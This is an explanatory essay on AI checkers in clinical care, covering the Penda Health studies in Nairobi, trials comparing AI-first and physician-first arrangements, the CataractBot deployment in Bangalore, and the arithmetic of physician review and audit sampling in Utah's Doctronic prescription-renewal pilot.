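An expert who decides first can still be swayed by the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts who had made their own estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's figure when they saw it, and that the AI's influence was stronger under time stress. Moving halfway can be reasonable, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either, but it is a mistake when the AI is badly wrong.

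Going first also carries the opposite risk, that the expert will defend the answer she has already given. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people often discounted advice more heavily the further it was from their first judgement. Experts might therefore dismiss an AI checker's alert when the disagreement is large, which is when the alert could matter most. But professionals may not all behave this way, since the paper also mentions clinicians who moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed at first.

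### Green, yellow and red

The largest tests of an AI checker come from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients are seen by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, and who usually have no physician to consult. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

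Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda built its checker, AI Consult. In the first version, officers had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs by itself on every visit. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the patient's history or the diagnosis, OpenAI's model GPT-4o reads what she has written so far and returns one of three colours:

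- Green is a check mark, which means that the AI has no concerns.
- Yellow is a ringing bell, for moderate concerns. The officer can open it or ignore it.
- Red is a pop-up for safety-critical problems. She must acknowledge it before going on, but may then leave her decision as it was.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of a patient whose officer had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis. The blood test in the record showed anaemia, which the diagnosis didn't mention. After the AI pointed this out, the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis so the patient could be treated for it.

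Penda first considered running the check when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take back. Checking section by section solved this, but some alerts now arrive before the officer has settled on a diagnosis. "The expert decides first" therefore describes each step better than the whole visit.

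Penda also had to decide how serious a problem had to be to trigger an alert. Early versions produced red alerts for gaps in the history that were real but too minor to follow up in a busy clinic, and for missing blood pressure readings in children, even though Penda doesn't routinely take them. Officers who get many alerts like these may start to ignore all of them, much as developers click through permission prompts. Penda loosened the criteria for history-taking but kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

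### Fewer errors in 39,849 visits

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate the records of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. Their main results start in March, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

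| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

Korom and colleagues also calculate that the AI prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The reductions are useful, but the raters still judged about half of the treatment plans faulty.

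Much of the benefit depended on whether clinicians acted on the alerts. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved. In the group without AI Consult, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. At first, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily have been chance. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed experienced colleagues to coach others, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

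The share of visits that started with a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the AI. They may have learned to avoid the mistakes, though some may only have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

Raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits whose last check on the diagnosis was red, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green. They found errors in the choice of tests in about 30% of visits, whatever the colour. A clinician who relaxes when she sees green could miss an error she would otherwise have caught.

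The results call for some caution because OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Also, when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than they would by chance on whether it contained an error. This low agreement makes the absolute error rates uncertain, but it probably doesn't favour either group, since the raters didn't know which group each visit came from.

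Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. In the AI group, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits. OpenAI says that staff filed 7 safety reports in the AI group and 5 in the other, and that the AI's advice didn't cause harm in any of these cases.

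### A trial that counted treatment failures

A randomised trial at Penda then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in collected the data by telephone, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

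Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77). But the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial is compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

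The AI group had slightly more failures, but the adjusted result leans toward fewer failures with the AI. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it is probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the AI and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where the AI group had most of the patients, perhaps because people there were sicker, the AI group would look worse for reasons unrelated to the AI.

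An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI lowers the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic, but the AI group has the higher rate overall because most of its patients came from Clinic A. Adjustment corrects for this, roughly by comparing patients within each clinic. It also keeps a few busy officers with many failures from dominating the result.

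The adjusted ratio is therefore the better guide, though it depends on a statistical model and is based on fewer than 200 failures. The model's estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Michigan Public reported the result as "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", which readers could easily take to mean that the AI group had fewer failures.

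### Better ratings without better outcomes

The family physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits in the trial. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the AI, whether for the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the completeness of the notes. Several explanations could reconcile these better ratings with the lack of a detectable effect on patients.

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which few interventions in primary care achieve. Most patients with a cold or a mild infection recover whatever the officer writes. If a third of the failures come from clinicians' mistakes and the AI prevents 15% of those, failures would fall from 2.0% to 1.9%. A trial would need roughly 600,000 patients to detect that change reliably. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's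 researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, who she thought had a cold. An alert from the AI prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, she said, she would have sent him home. If his cold had then cleared up, the visit might well have counted as a success in the trial.

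The AI may have improved the notes more than the care. Officers could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, so a plan might look more complete to a reviewer even if the patient received much the same advice and treatment. The more specific measures of practice give this some support. Agweyu and colleagues found no detectable difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure, although these estimates were imprecise. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the AI cost to run.

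Finally, officers often didn't do what the AI advised. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in 28.4% of cases. Since most of the advice was good and officers seldom followed it fully, most of the unjustified responses were probably failures to act on a good alert. Officers may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient being unable to afford a test.

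The control group may also have been an imperfect measure of unassisted care. The trial began four days after the earlier Penda study ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from months of alerts. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other.

### Judgements by physicians who saw the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether better notes mean better care, working with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model gave feedback on the plan, and the health worker revised it if she wished. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient from scratch and provided the actual treatment. Later the physician judged both versions of the health worker's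 plan without being told which was which.

The health workers said the feedback helped them give better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. But the physicians found an error in 64.2% of the original plans, and the rate for the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed drug, but they included more tests of no clinical use.

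The results for laboratory tests were similar. After the feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and one of each was positive. They dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the AI had told the health worker to treat only if the test was positive, but she removed the test and kept the drug.

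Academic physicians who read only the records found errors in fewer plans than the physicians who had examined the patients, and a larger drop in errors after revision. Abaluck and colleagues gave the academics the notes of 59 patients, chosen because the clinic's physician had seen serious potential harm or a large change between the original and revised plans. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. The physicians who had examined the same patients found errors in 93% and 90%.

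The disagreement seems to come largely from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted more treatment for them, which the academics valued more than the clinic's physicians did. It isn't clear who was right. The academics had more training and may have been thinking of the risk of strokes years later. The clinic's physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the tablets. Both Penda studies relied on reviewers who read records, and someone who had examined the patients might have judged the results less favourably.

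In the study by Abaluck and colleagues, the AI recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest were unclear. Health workers followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer and 34% of those that would have taken it further away, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. This comparison treats the physician's plan as correct, which it won't always have been, and another AI model classified the recommendations. But people using a checker that is right only about half the time have to be able to tell when it is right, and these health workers had too little training for that. They said that, outside the study, they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician.

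Some of the bad advice came from notes that lacked detail. When Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's account of the patient's symptoms with the physician's, the AI's advice about laboratory tests improved, but its advice about drugs hardly changed. A checker that reads only the expert's notes can flag that she hasn't recorded whether the man with the cough has lost weight, but it can't detect the weight loss itself.

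### Before or after the doctor's own opinion

Unlike these studies, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that answers after the expert with one that answers first. In the trial, 70 US physicians worked on up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first using ordinary references, pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and could then revise them. In both groups the AI, a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions, could also show where its answers and the physician's agreed and differed, and critique each diagnosis.

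| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored clearly higher with either arrangement than with ordinary references. The 3-point gap between the two arrangements could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the parts that matter most for treatment, the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first, though the interval, from 1.1 to 16 points, only just excludes zero.

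This is evidence against the simple view that going first protects experts and so improves their decisions. The AI did at least as well as the physicians on these cases, so being influenced by its answer would usually have helped them. Going first should help when the AI is wrong, but the trial's average scores don't separate out those cases. Written cases also suit the AI, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and written down the relevant findings.

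The AI also anchored on the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, but only 3% of the time when it worked first. This happened even though Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to disregard the physician's answers. An AI that echoes the expert is a poor checker, because its agreement reassures her without adding evidence. A safer design would have the AI analyse the case before it receives her answer and hide the result until she has finished. Penda's checker can't fully do this, because the notes it reads are the officer's own account of the patient.

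The AI's influence is easier to measure when the physician goes first, because her decision without the AI is on record. Among physicians who went first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's opinion, and fell in 12. A clinic could keep the same count to learn how often the AI's opinion makes a physician's answer worse.

Having the AI check after the expert decided added little or no time. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 when the physician did. At Penda, the median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult.

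### When the pair beats the better partner

In the written cases, the AI alone scored slightly higher than the physicians who used it, though the difference could be chance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had earlier found a similar pattern across many tasks by combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did considerably better than people alone, but on average slightly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

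The average hides a large split. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination usually beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

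Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI over themselves. People who judge hotel reviews little better than chance can't tell which of the AI's verdicts to reject. The health workers in Kano seem to have had the same difficulty, while the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial improved far more often than they got worse.

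Combinations performed worse when people had to choose between fixed options, and seemed to perform better when people were creating something, such as text or images. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results apply fairly well to an AI checker. But they offer little evidence on whether the person should form an opinion first.

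Most of that research predates today's generative AI. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same researchers, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, with people performing about half a standard deviation better with AI than alone. Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This last result is tentative because it is a correlation across very different experiments, and only a small part of the data includes the AI working alone.

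It does fit what happened to the baby in Nairobi. The AI flagged a number that Njeri had passed over, and she found the murmur with a stethoscope, which the AI couldn't have done. An alert that prompts the expert to examine or ask about something gives her new evidence, whereas one that only proposes another diagnosis leaves her to choose between two opinions based on the same notes.

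## Correcting answers after delivery and auditing by sample

Penda's clinical officers got the AI's alerts before the patient left the clinic. An expert can also check work after it has reached the patient, either by reviewing every answer and correcting the bad ones or by auditing a sample of finished cases. The patient doesn't have to wait for the expert, but may have acted on a mistake by the time the expert finds it.

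Correcting a wrong answer mainly helps the patient who received it. Audits show how often the AI makes mistakes and what needs fixing, which mainly helps later patients.

### An answer in nine seconds and a check hours later

*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a 24-week deployment of CataractBot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, at an eye hospital in Bangalore, India. Cataract patients and the relatives or friends looking after them sent it questions on WhatsApp, and it answered only from material the hospital had prepared.

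CataractBot replied in about nine seconds on average and marked its answer as unverified. The patient's surgeon then received the question and answer and was asked whether the answer was accurate and complete. If she pressed "yes", the patient was told that an expert had verified it. If she pressed "no", he was told to wait for a correction. She then typed a few words, which the chatbot combined with its first answer to produce the corrected version it sent him. Patient coordinators, who handle matters such as scheduling and insurance, did the same for logistical questions.

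The hospital's staff had practical reasons for sending answers before an expert checked them. Before building *CataractBot*, Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed four eye doctors and two coordinators. The doctors saw about 50 patients a day and performed about ten cataract operations, so they could be out of reach for hours. Patients who got no answer asked friends or searched online, so without a quick answer from the system, many would probably have relied on a worse source that was also unverified.

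In the 24-week deployment, 318 people sent 1,992 messages, and five doctors and two coordinators checked the answers. Their checks came an average of 160 minutes after the question, but many patients waited longer. If the surgeon hadn't responded within three hours, the software also sent the question to a second doctor, which happened with about half of the medical questions.

| | Medical questions | Logistical questions |
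|---|---|---|
| The chatbot replied "I don't know" | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| Experts judged the answer accurate and complete | 84.5% | 69.5% |
| No expert verified the answer | 1.3% | 25.1% |

Experts judged 65.60% of the chatbot's answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks of the study and 84.62% in the last four, as the hospital added experts' corrections to the reference material. Nobody independently rechecked the answers the experts approved, so some of the increase could have come from experts becoming more lenient or pressing "yes" more quickly. But leniency can't explain why the chatbot also replied "I don't know" less often.

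Experts neglected logistical questions for a different reason than approval fatigue. Many people wanted to know when to come in for surgery, but CataractBot had no access to the hospital's schedule. A coordinator could look up one patient's appointment but couldn't add the answer to the shared material, so looking it up didn't save her any later work. The questions also came in a rush on the day before surgery, often from people who had already asked once. In about one in eight of the neglected cases, an expert marked the answer wrong but never supplied a correction, despite reminders, and the patient, who had been told to wait for an answer, never received one.

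When a question was unclear, the expert might use the correction to ask the patient for his hospital number or tell him to repeat the question. CataractBot treated the patient's reply as a new question and often answered "I don't know". A doctor who corrects answers after delivery therefore needs a way to talk to the patient, as the doctors supervising Alan's chatbot Mo had.

### Acting on an answer before the correction arrives

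A correction prevents harm only if the expert catches the error and the patient hasn't yet acted on it. So

**errors corrected in time = wrong answers × share the expert catches × share of patients who have not yet acted**

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers and a doctor who reviews them after delivery catches 80. If nine in ten patients haven't acted when her correction arrives, she corrects 72 in time. If the questions are about what to do this evening and only three in ten patients haven't acted, she corrects 24 in time. If she had reviewed the answers before delivery and caught the same share, she would have stopped 80 in either case.

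But a gate at the Bangalore hospital would also have delayed the good medical answers, about 85 of every 100, by more than two and a half hours on average. Of the answers experts rejected, 45% were "I don't know", which was unlikely to mislead anyone. Only about 8% of the corrections to medical answers changed a fact, or roughly 15 of 1,260 answers, and some of those changes reflected a doctor's preference. For example, the chatbot told one patient he could eat his usual diet after surgery, and the doctor told him to avoid oily food.

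Sachdeva and colleagues also searched the answers for invented statements and found them in only five. In one that could have mattered, a patient wrote just "Reports?", and CataractBot replied that his test reports were already with the surgical team, although it had no way of knowing that. A patient who believed this might have left the reports at home. The study doesn't establish how often people acted on an answer before an expert checked it, or whether the "unverified" label led them to wait.

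How well later correction works depends more on when the patient will act than on whether the question is medical:

| Question | When the patient is likely to act | Is a check after 160 minutes soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
| When can I use my sewing machine after the operation? | Weeks later | Almost always |
| Do the drops go in both eyes or only the one with the cataract? | At the next dose | Sometimes |
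| Can I drink coffee before surgery tomorrow? | Tonight or tomorrow morning | Only if someone checks this evening |
| My eye hurts and I suddenly can't see well | Now | No |

CataractBot sorted questions by subject to decide whether a doctor or a coordinator should check them. Sorting them by urgency as well would let a doctor see a question about coffee tomorrow morning before one about sewing next month. The last question in the table, which is invented, shouldn't get a reassuring automatic answer, because a patient who waits for the correction could lose time he needs for treatment.

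The harm must also be reversible. A correction can get a patient to stop washing his hair too soon, but if he has already missed his operation, he needs a new date. Models newer than GPT-4 would probably make fewer factual mistakes, which would leave fewer errors to correct, but they wouldn't make the doctors faster or give the chatbot access to the surgery schedule.

### Utah's plan to withdraw prior review

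Prescription renewals usually leave more time for correction. The patient is already taking the drug, so a wrong renewal typically continues a treatment that should have been changed or stopped. That can be dangerous within days for some drugs, but with many others a physician can still help the patient by correcting the mistake a week later.

Utah's pilot with Doctronic tries to exploit this. The Utah Department of Commerce announced it in January 2026 as the first programme in the country to give an AI a legal role in decisions on prescription renewals (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). Patients prove their identity and upload a photograph of the pill bottle or label, which the software compares with prescription records held by the Surescripts network. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent tests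 and whether the treatment is working. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

The stages are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title:

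| Stage | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Moving from stage one to stage two saves patients time, but physicians still review every renewal. They save time only in stage three, when they review a sample. If a service handled 10,000 renewals a month and each review took three minutes, reviewing them all would take 500 physician hours a month, and reviewing a 5–10% sample would take 25 to 50.

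Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. In stage two, a pharmacist who notices a problem might stop a bad renewal before a physician has looked at it. Patients can also ask for a human reviewer at any point.

The state later changed the threshold for leaving stage one, which is why published accounts of it differ. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must also approve the move. The FAQ gives the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, but the signed agreement defines it by number of patients. The two measures can differ because one patient may renew several drugs.

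The new rule requires much more review. The original drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs, eye drugs and blood thinners. If those are the groups, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can move past prior review. Rarely prescribed drugs will stay under prior review longest. This makes sense because success with common blood pressure tablets is weak evidence about blood thinners.

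### What the physicians agreed with

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

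Out of every 100 requests, physicians accepted the AI's recommendation to renew in about 66 and wanted more information on 6 or 7. Of the 28 that the AI did not recommend renewing, they thought it was right in about 19 and overcautious in about 9.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the state has started an independent review. The company's physicians may still have judged the cases correctly, and they did object to some renewals. But the results would be more convincing if outside physicians had reviewed the same cases without knowing what the AI had recommended.

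In another reported figure, at least one of two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had wanted more information, so her review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If she had also reviewed the renewals that the first physician approved, and had objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the total. We don't know how often she would have objected.

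The second reviews raised the figure from 91% to 97%, so the second physicians must have sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. Many disagreements therefore came from differences between physicians, not clear mistakes by the AI. Similarly, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

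This also makes a very high agreement rate hard to interpret. If two careful physicians agree on 91% of renewals, an AI that made no real mistakes might still agree with a reviewer on only about 91%. Agreement of 99% could mean the cases had become easier, or that reviewers had started deferring to the AI.

The physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. They could ask for more, and did in 9% of cases, but they couldn't know about a hospital visit the patient forgot to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses this problem. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full medical record may show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop the drug.

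### The medical board and the state

The Utah Medical Licensing Board called for suspension in a letter written on 20 April 2026. Besides its clinical objections, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the division's director and the head of the AI office argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of the safeguards they had suggested. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and said the board should have agreed on it in a public meeting.

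The state had a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a weaker one to the board's larger concern, since the pilot was meant to find out whether physicians could stop approving renewals in advance. The state described how the later stages would work and promised that each would depend on demonstrated safety. But a safe first stage is only partial evidence that the later ones will be safe, because the physician may prevent harm that would have shown the AI to be unsafe on its own.

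Other groups made the same objection about the later stages. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned in May that human review could become "episodic rather than continuous". In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The best argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals may get little review too. The state's May memorandum points out that physicians often approve refills from a queue without much review of recent tests, and that pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based on past prescriptions. Patients are also harmed when they run out of medicine. Comparing the pilot with a perfect physician who reads the whole record is therefore too demanding.

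But the memorandum concedes that precise national data on how carefully physicians review renewals are limited, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. An emergency doctor who lacks a patient's old records can still examine the patient.

The criticism changed the pilot. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. It also proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners, and refer the case to a physician if any answer is "yes". Flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, have since been removed from the list. The office and the board now have a joint working group.

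The federal government seems unlikely to settle the matter. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it didn't plan to intervene, although federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions.

### The newer pilots

Doctronic's initial 12-month term ended in October 2026, and any continuation required a new decision by the state. By then Utah had authorised two more refill pilots, by Legion Health and August AI. It had also authorised two pilots in which the AI does more than renew a doctor's prescription. Nolla Health's system may diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams and gels, and Expect Fitness's may assess patients and give them physical therapy exercises.

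Legion's pilot has the same three stages but stricter requirements. A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests in advance, and the rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98%, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%. Legion then moves to monthly random samples. The October 2025 Doctronic agreement made agreement with physicians a benchmark but set no minimum. Doctronic's early rate of 91% would have fallen below Legion's minimums, although the companies handle different drugs and may count disagreements differently.

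According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the two pilots that go beyond refills have even stricter rules. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every AI prescription. The company may apply to move to review after delivery only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and none in which the AI missed a condition that should have stopped it. In the final stage, physicians audit at least 10% of cases each month and review every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. If there is a severe adverse event or critical system failure, the AI's independent work is paused and physicians again review every case.

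That last rule gives the audit some force, which the statistics tutors' weekly reading of chats mostly lacked.

### How much 250 clean cases can prove

The arithmetic for testing an escalation threshold also shows what 250 renewals without a serious error would prove. If the AI makes serious errors at a rate p, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean result is

**chance of no errors in n cases = (1 − p)ⁿ**

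If the true error rate p were 1.2%, the chance of finding no errors in 250 cases would be about 5%. Finding none therefore gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives a quick approximation of this limit, and 3 ÷ 250 is 1.2%.

A much lower error rate can still be serious. If the true rate were 0.2%, the chance of finding no errors in 250 cases would be 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 61%. Yet at that rate, a service that handled 10,000 renewals a month would make an average of 20 serious errors every month.

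| Clean cases | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The second row corresponds to the first two stages of the original Doctronic plan, if each patient made one request. Reviewing a thousand more cases makes the evidence much stronger, but any errors in those cases reach the pharmacy before the review. At a true error rate of 0.2%, there would be about two such errors.

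These figures also assume that physicians find every serious error. If they find only a share d of them, the chance that they report none is (1 − p × d)ⁿ. With a detection rate of 30%, as in the earlier invented example, 250 cases with no reported errors would be compatible with a true rate of serious errors of about 4%. Physicians may do much better on renewals, but nobody has published their detection rate. Planting faulty renewals among the real ones would measure it, as long as someone removed the faulty ones before they reached a pharmacy.

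The mix of drugs also matters. If blood thinners made up 4% of renewals, 250 prescriptions would include about ten of them. Even if all ten were correct, the error rate for blood thinners could be as high as 26%. Utah's revised threshold solves much of this problem by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group. The 1.2% limit then applies to blood thinners alone, though one unusually dangerous drug can still go unnoticed in a group of safer ones.

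A minimum agreement rate is subject to the same uncertainty. To exceed 98% in 250 cases, Legion's AI can have at most four disagreements. If its true disagreement rate were 3%, it would still pass about 13% of the time. That risk is tolerable for a first test, particularly as physicians would review the next 1,000 requests soon afterwards, but it is a reason to keep the second stage.

The test results also describe only the patients and software tested. The state's memorandum mentions an unknown bias in who chooses to use the service. Early users might be healthier than later ones, or more of them might be unable to get a doctor to renew their drugs. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been overcautious. Patients whose requests the AI sent to a physician unnecessarily would welcome this. But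 the new approvals would come from the cases in which the AI had been least confident, and the earlier 250 would provide little evidence on those.

TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, raised a similar worry about "scope creep". Once a state or hospital has accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny the first version received. A sensible rule would return any category of renewals affected by such a change to prior review until enough new cases had accumulated.

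### What a monthly sample can find

An audit that reviews 10% of finished cases misses about nine in ten errors, so it is a poor way to protect individual patients. It is mainly useful for detecting problems with the service.

Whether it does so depends on how many cases it contains. If a sample takes a share f of the cases, each error has a chance of 1 − f of escaping it. The chance that all of them escape is this number multiplied by itself once for each error:

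| Renewals a month | Serious errors, at 0.2% | Chance that a 5% sample includes none | Chance that a 10% sample includes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 36% | 12% |
| 50,000 | 100 | 0.6% | less than 0.01% |

At 1,000 renewals a month, the audit would usually contain no serious errors, so the company could go many months without learning that it makes about two a month. A fixed percentage works worst for a small service, so it would be better to set a minimum number of reviews as well, even if that meant reading most cases at first. A very large service could use a smaller percentage, because 2,500 reviews give nearly the same precision whether they come from 50,000 renewals or 500,000.

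Finding one error can help auditors find many more. Suppose an auditor finds that Doctronic's AI misread "twice daily" on one pharmacy's labels. Doctronic must log every decision its AI makes, so the company could search for other renewals with the same label and correct those too. The audit would protect patients whose cases weren't in the sample. Searching the logs works less well for isolated mistakes, such as one patient misunderstanding a question about dizziness.

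A monthly audit is also slow. A patient could have taken a wrongly renewed drug for several weeks before a physician read the case. Spreading the same number of reviews over the month would find errors sooner without taking more physician time. For the most dangerous drugs, even a daily sample is too little, because it doesn't protect patients whose cases aren't sampled. The state's memorandum therefore proposed regular physician visits for people taking certain blood thinners.

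### Random samples and risky cases

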